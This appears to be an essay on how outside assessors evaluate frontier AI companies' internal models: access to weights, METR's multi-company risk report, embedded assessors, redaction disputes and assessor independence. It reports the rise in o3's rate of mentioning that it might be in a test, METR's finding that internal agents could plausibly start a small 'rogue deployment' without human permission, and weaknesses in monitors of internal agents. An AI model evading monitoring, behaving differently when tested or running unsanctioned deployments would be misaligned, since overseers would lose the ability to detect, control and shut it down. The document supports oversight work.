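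Assessors with black-box access have to guess which questions will expose a problem, and can easily miss a rare problem. If they have the weights, they can calculate which changes to a question would push the model towards a bad answer, or retrain it to reveal abilities it does not normally show. Documents and training data help them trace a problem to its source. The experiment with a planted objective supports this argument, because the only team that failed was the one without the weights and the training data.

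Assessors cannot learn all of a model's history even from its finished weights. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that the rate at which OpenAI's o3 mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to more than 20% during one stage of its training. An assessor who received only the final version could measure the final rate but would not know when it had risen or which training tasks had caused the rise.

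The risks of internal use also depend on facts outside the model, such as which systems it can reach and whether anyone reads the alerts about it. Outsiders could test a copy of those systems built by the developer, but they would struggle to verify that the copy was accurate, and it would soon be out of date.

Companies object that this much access could leak their secrets, or even their weights. Casper and colleagues replied that assessors can work without taking anything away, either through a secure interface or on the company's premises, as inspectors do in other industries.

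### The four-company risk report as a procedure

METR's Frontier Risk Report tested a version of this between February and March 2026 and, unusually, covered several companies at once. The procedure had five steps:

1. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited chains of thought.
2. They provided non-public information on what those models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was.
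3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
4. Each company approved the non-public facts about itself that METR could publish.
5. METR wrote a public report and sent the companies a draft a week in advance, for information and not for approval.

The companies could therefore withhold evidence but had no right to approve the whole report. METR opened the report by stating that no company had redacted anything important to the conclusions except where the text noted it. Because METR assessed companies rather than particular models, it could repeat the assessment without waiting for a model release.

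METR mainly examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one but could not yet make it very hard to shut down, and it expected that to change substantially within months. A system card for a single released model could not have given the public this information about four companies.

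METR acknowledged that a company could leave silently at any point before it approved the use of its information. If a fifth company had joined and then left after seeing a bad draft, readers would never have known. METR also reported removals only when it considered them highly relevant, and it removed some interesting details without a note. Its need for good relations with the companies affected how hard it resisted redactions. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that it considered hard to defend and not very relevant. One reader commented that the evaluator needs this relationship more than the company needs to be evaluated.

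### Assessors who work inside the company

An embedded assessor usually works in the company's offices, with much the same access as an employee who does similar work. METR tried this at Anthropic in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks testing part of the system that monitors internal agents and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. METR and Redwood Research then worked at OpenAI for six days after the Hugging Face breach. They could not question the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

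The idea became company policy within weeks. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded assessors in September, and Sam Altman made a similar commitment for OpenAI. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of its conclusions. Under the approach METR set out the same week, a company may redact non-public information, but METR may reveal that it did so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

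Charnock, Williams and colleagues would go further by having assessors work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every three months. Assessors could see anything they asked for unless the company gave them a specific reason for refusing. The company would publish a plan for acting on their recommendations. Assessors would take serious unresolved concerns to the company's board and, as the assessment system matured, to a government body.

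Banks and nuclear plants already admit inspectors on roughly these terms, and their rules offer ways to protect secrets. Assessors can be required to use only company computers and leave their notes for lawyers to check. A waiting period can stop them from joining a competitor right away. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. An AI company's employees can often move to a rival much sooner, so an assessor under such rules might be less likely than an employee to take secrets to one.

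Legal exposure is harder to manage. After a security consultant investigated a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over the consultant's report. An AI company that invites assessors in could create similar evidence against itself, which a rival that refuses would avoid. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest that an exit clause could let a developer withdraw before publication. This would make companies more willing to take part, but the worst findings would be the most likely to go unpublished. At the least, the assessor should be free to announce that a company withdrew.

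### Publishing the evidence or only the verdict

If an assessor sees everything but announces only that the risk is low, the public has to trust both its honesty and its judgment. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that trusting its judgment should not be necessary. Outside scientists will have to trust that an assessor such as METR isn't lying about what it saw, but they should be able to read its evidence and reach their own view.

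Cotra gives three reasons. Companies learn how their competitors handle safety mainly from published documents, because sharing details privately is legally and socially difficult, and they need enough detail to try a method on their own systems. Scientists outside the industry could help set standards if they had the facts. Their incentives are different, since a catastrophe would harm them but they would make much less money from faster progress. And when assessors publish their evidence and methods, other people can tell who was thorough, so companies can't easily get away with choosing friendly assessors.

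Defenders of confidential audits argue first that some information should not be published. Anthropic says that some safety-relevant information could help malicious people, and that some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It would therefore give assessors deep access and have them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. Staff may also answer more frankly in private. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. METR's report on the Hugging Face breach, for instance, explained its methods but did not include the prompts or code behind the analysis.

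A deeper disagreement concerns what assessors should do with their access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors verify or disprove a developer's safety claims and report the results publicly. California's "trust but verify" model gives public officials a similar job. Cotra thinks this is premature because most of the companies' claims about loss of control are too vague to verify and leave out important questions. In Cotra's view, investigators should first produce much more evidence, as scientists do when exploring a new subject.

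Cotra's objection applies less to the Californian law than to the slogan. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also value SB 53 because it will generate evidence for later policy. But the summaries of internal risks go only to officials, so the outside scientists Cotra wants to involve cannot study them. Apollo Research's approach has one advantage over Cotra's, because it requires a company to commit to a claim precise enough to be proved false. An assessor could both test the few precise claims that exist and investigate freely where the company has made none.

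### What redaction removed in November

The first large test of these arrangements came on 5 November, after METR spent about 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

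Anthropic's reason is good, because details of how a company doubled its pace would help others do the same. But it applies to nearly all the best evidence on this subject, so the public may never see the facts behind the verdicts it most needs to check. METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. This strengthens Cotra's case, because it is harder for readers to accept a verdict without the evidence when competent people might have reached a different one.

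The public still learned something from confidential access. In August, Anthropic had stated publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two and it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold. Only someone with both versions could show that the public statement, though not false, left out uncertainty that changed its meaning.

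More access can lead to more redaction. Anthropic could have vetoed all of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), yet it removed nothing. The reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report. The November team had a stronger right to publish and much more material that Anthropic wanted to protect. So the number of redactions is a poor measure of a company's openness, and readers need to know how much the assessor saw.

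A second assessor could reduce the problem cheaply by reading the redacted evidence under the same duty of confidentiality and announcing whether it agreed with the first. If the two disagreed, the public would at least learn that the verdict depended heavily on judgment.

### Whether assessors are independent and numerous enough

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

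Chan and Huamani report that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Its November findings also count against the idea that Anthropic controls it, since they challenged the company's public position in the same month that Anthropic planned what could be the largest public share sale in history. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because an assessor that can lose access at any time has a reason to be cautious even if nobody threatens to withdraw it.

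Illinois will require audits, but each developer will "retain" its own auditor, so it will presumably choose and pay the people who judge it. British financial regulation has a better arrangement, in which the regulator can order an expert report on a bank, choose the expert and make the bank pay. Under such a rule, an AI company could not replace a critical assessor with a friendlier one.

Assessors who hold secrets are also targets for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, then probed its systems in May and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. The risk of theft is another reason to keep the most sensitive material on the developer's own computers.

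Regulators would need their own experts to understand what assessors and companies send them, and there are few to hire. California's Office of Emergency Services mostly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that the state will have to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI. As an illustration of the shortage, one contributor to their study has since moved to that office, another to Anthropic and a third to OpenAI.

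If six assessors are the right number for one company, the four companies in METR's risk report would need 24, all able to follow the work of senior AI researchers. Charnock, Williams and colleagues warn that assessment organisations may have to move staff away from pre-release testing. The researchers also expect growing demand to create more capacity over time. Until then, regulators could concentrate the available assessors on the companies with the most capable internal models, whether or not those companies are about to release anything.
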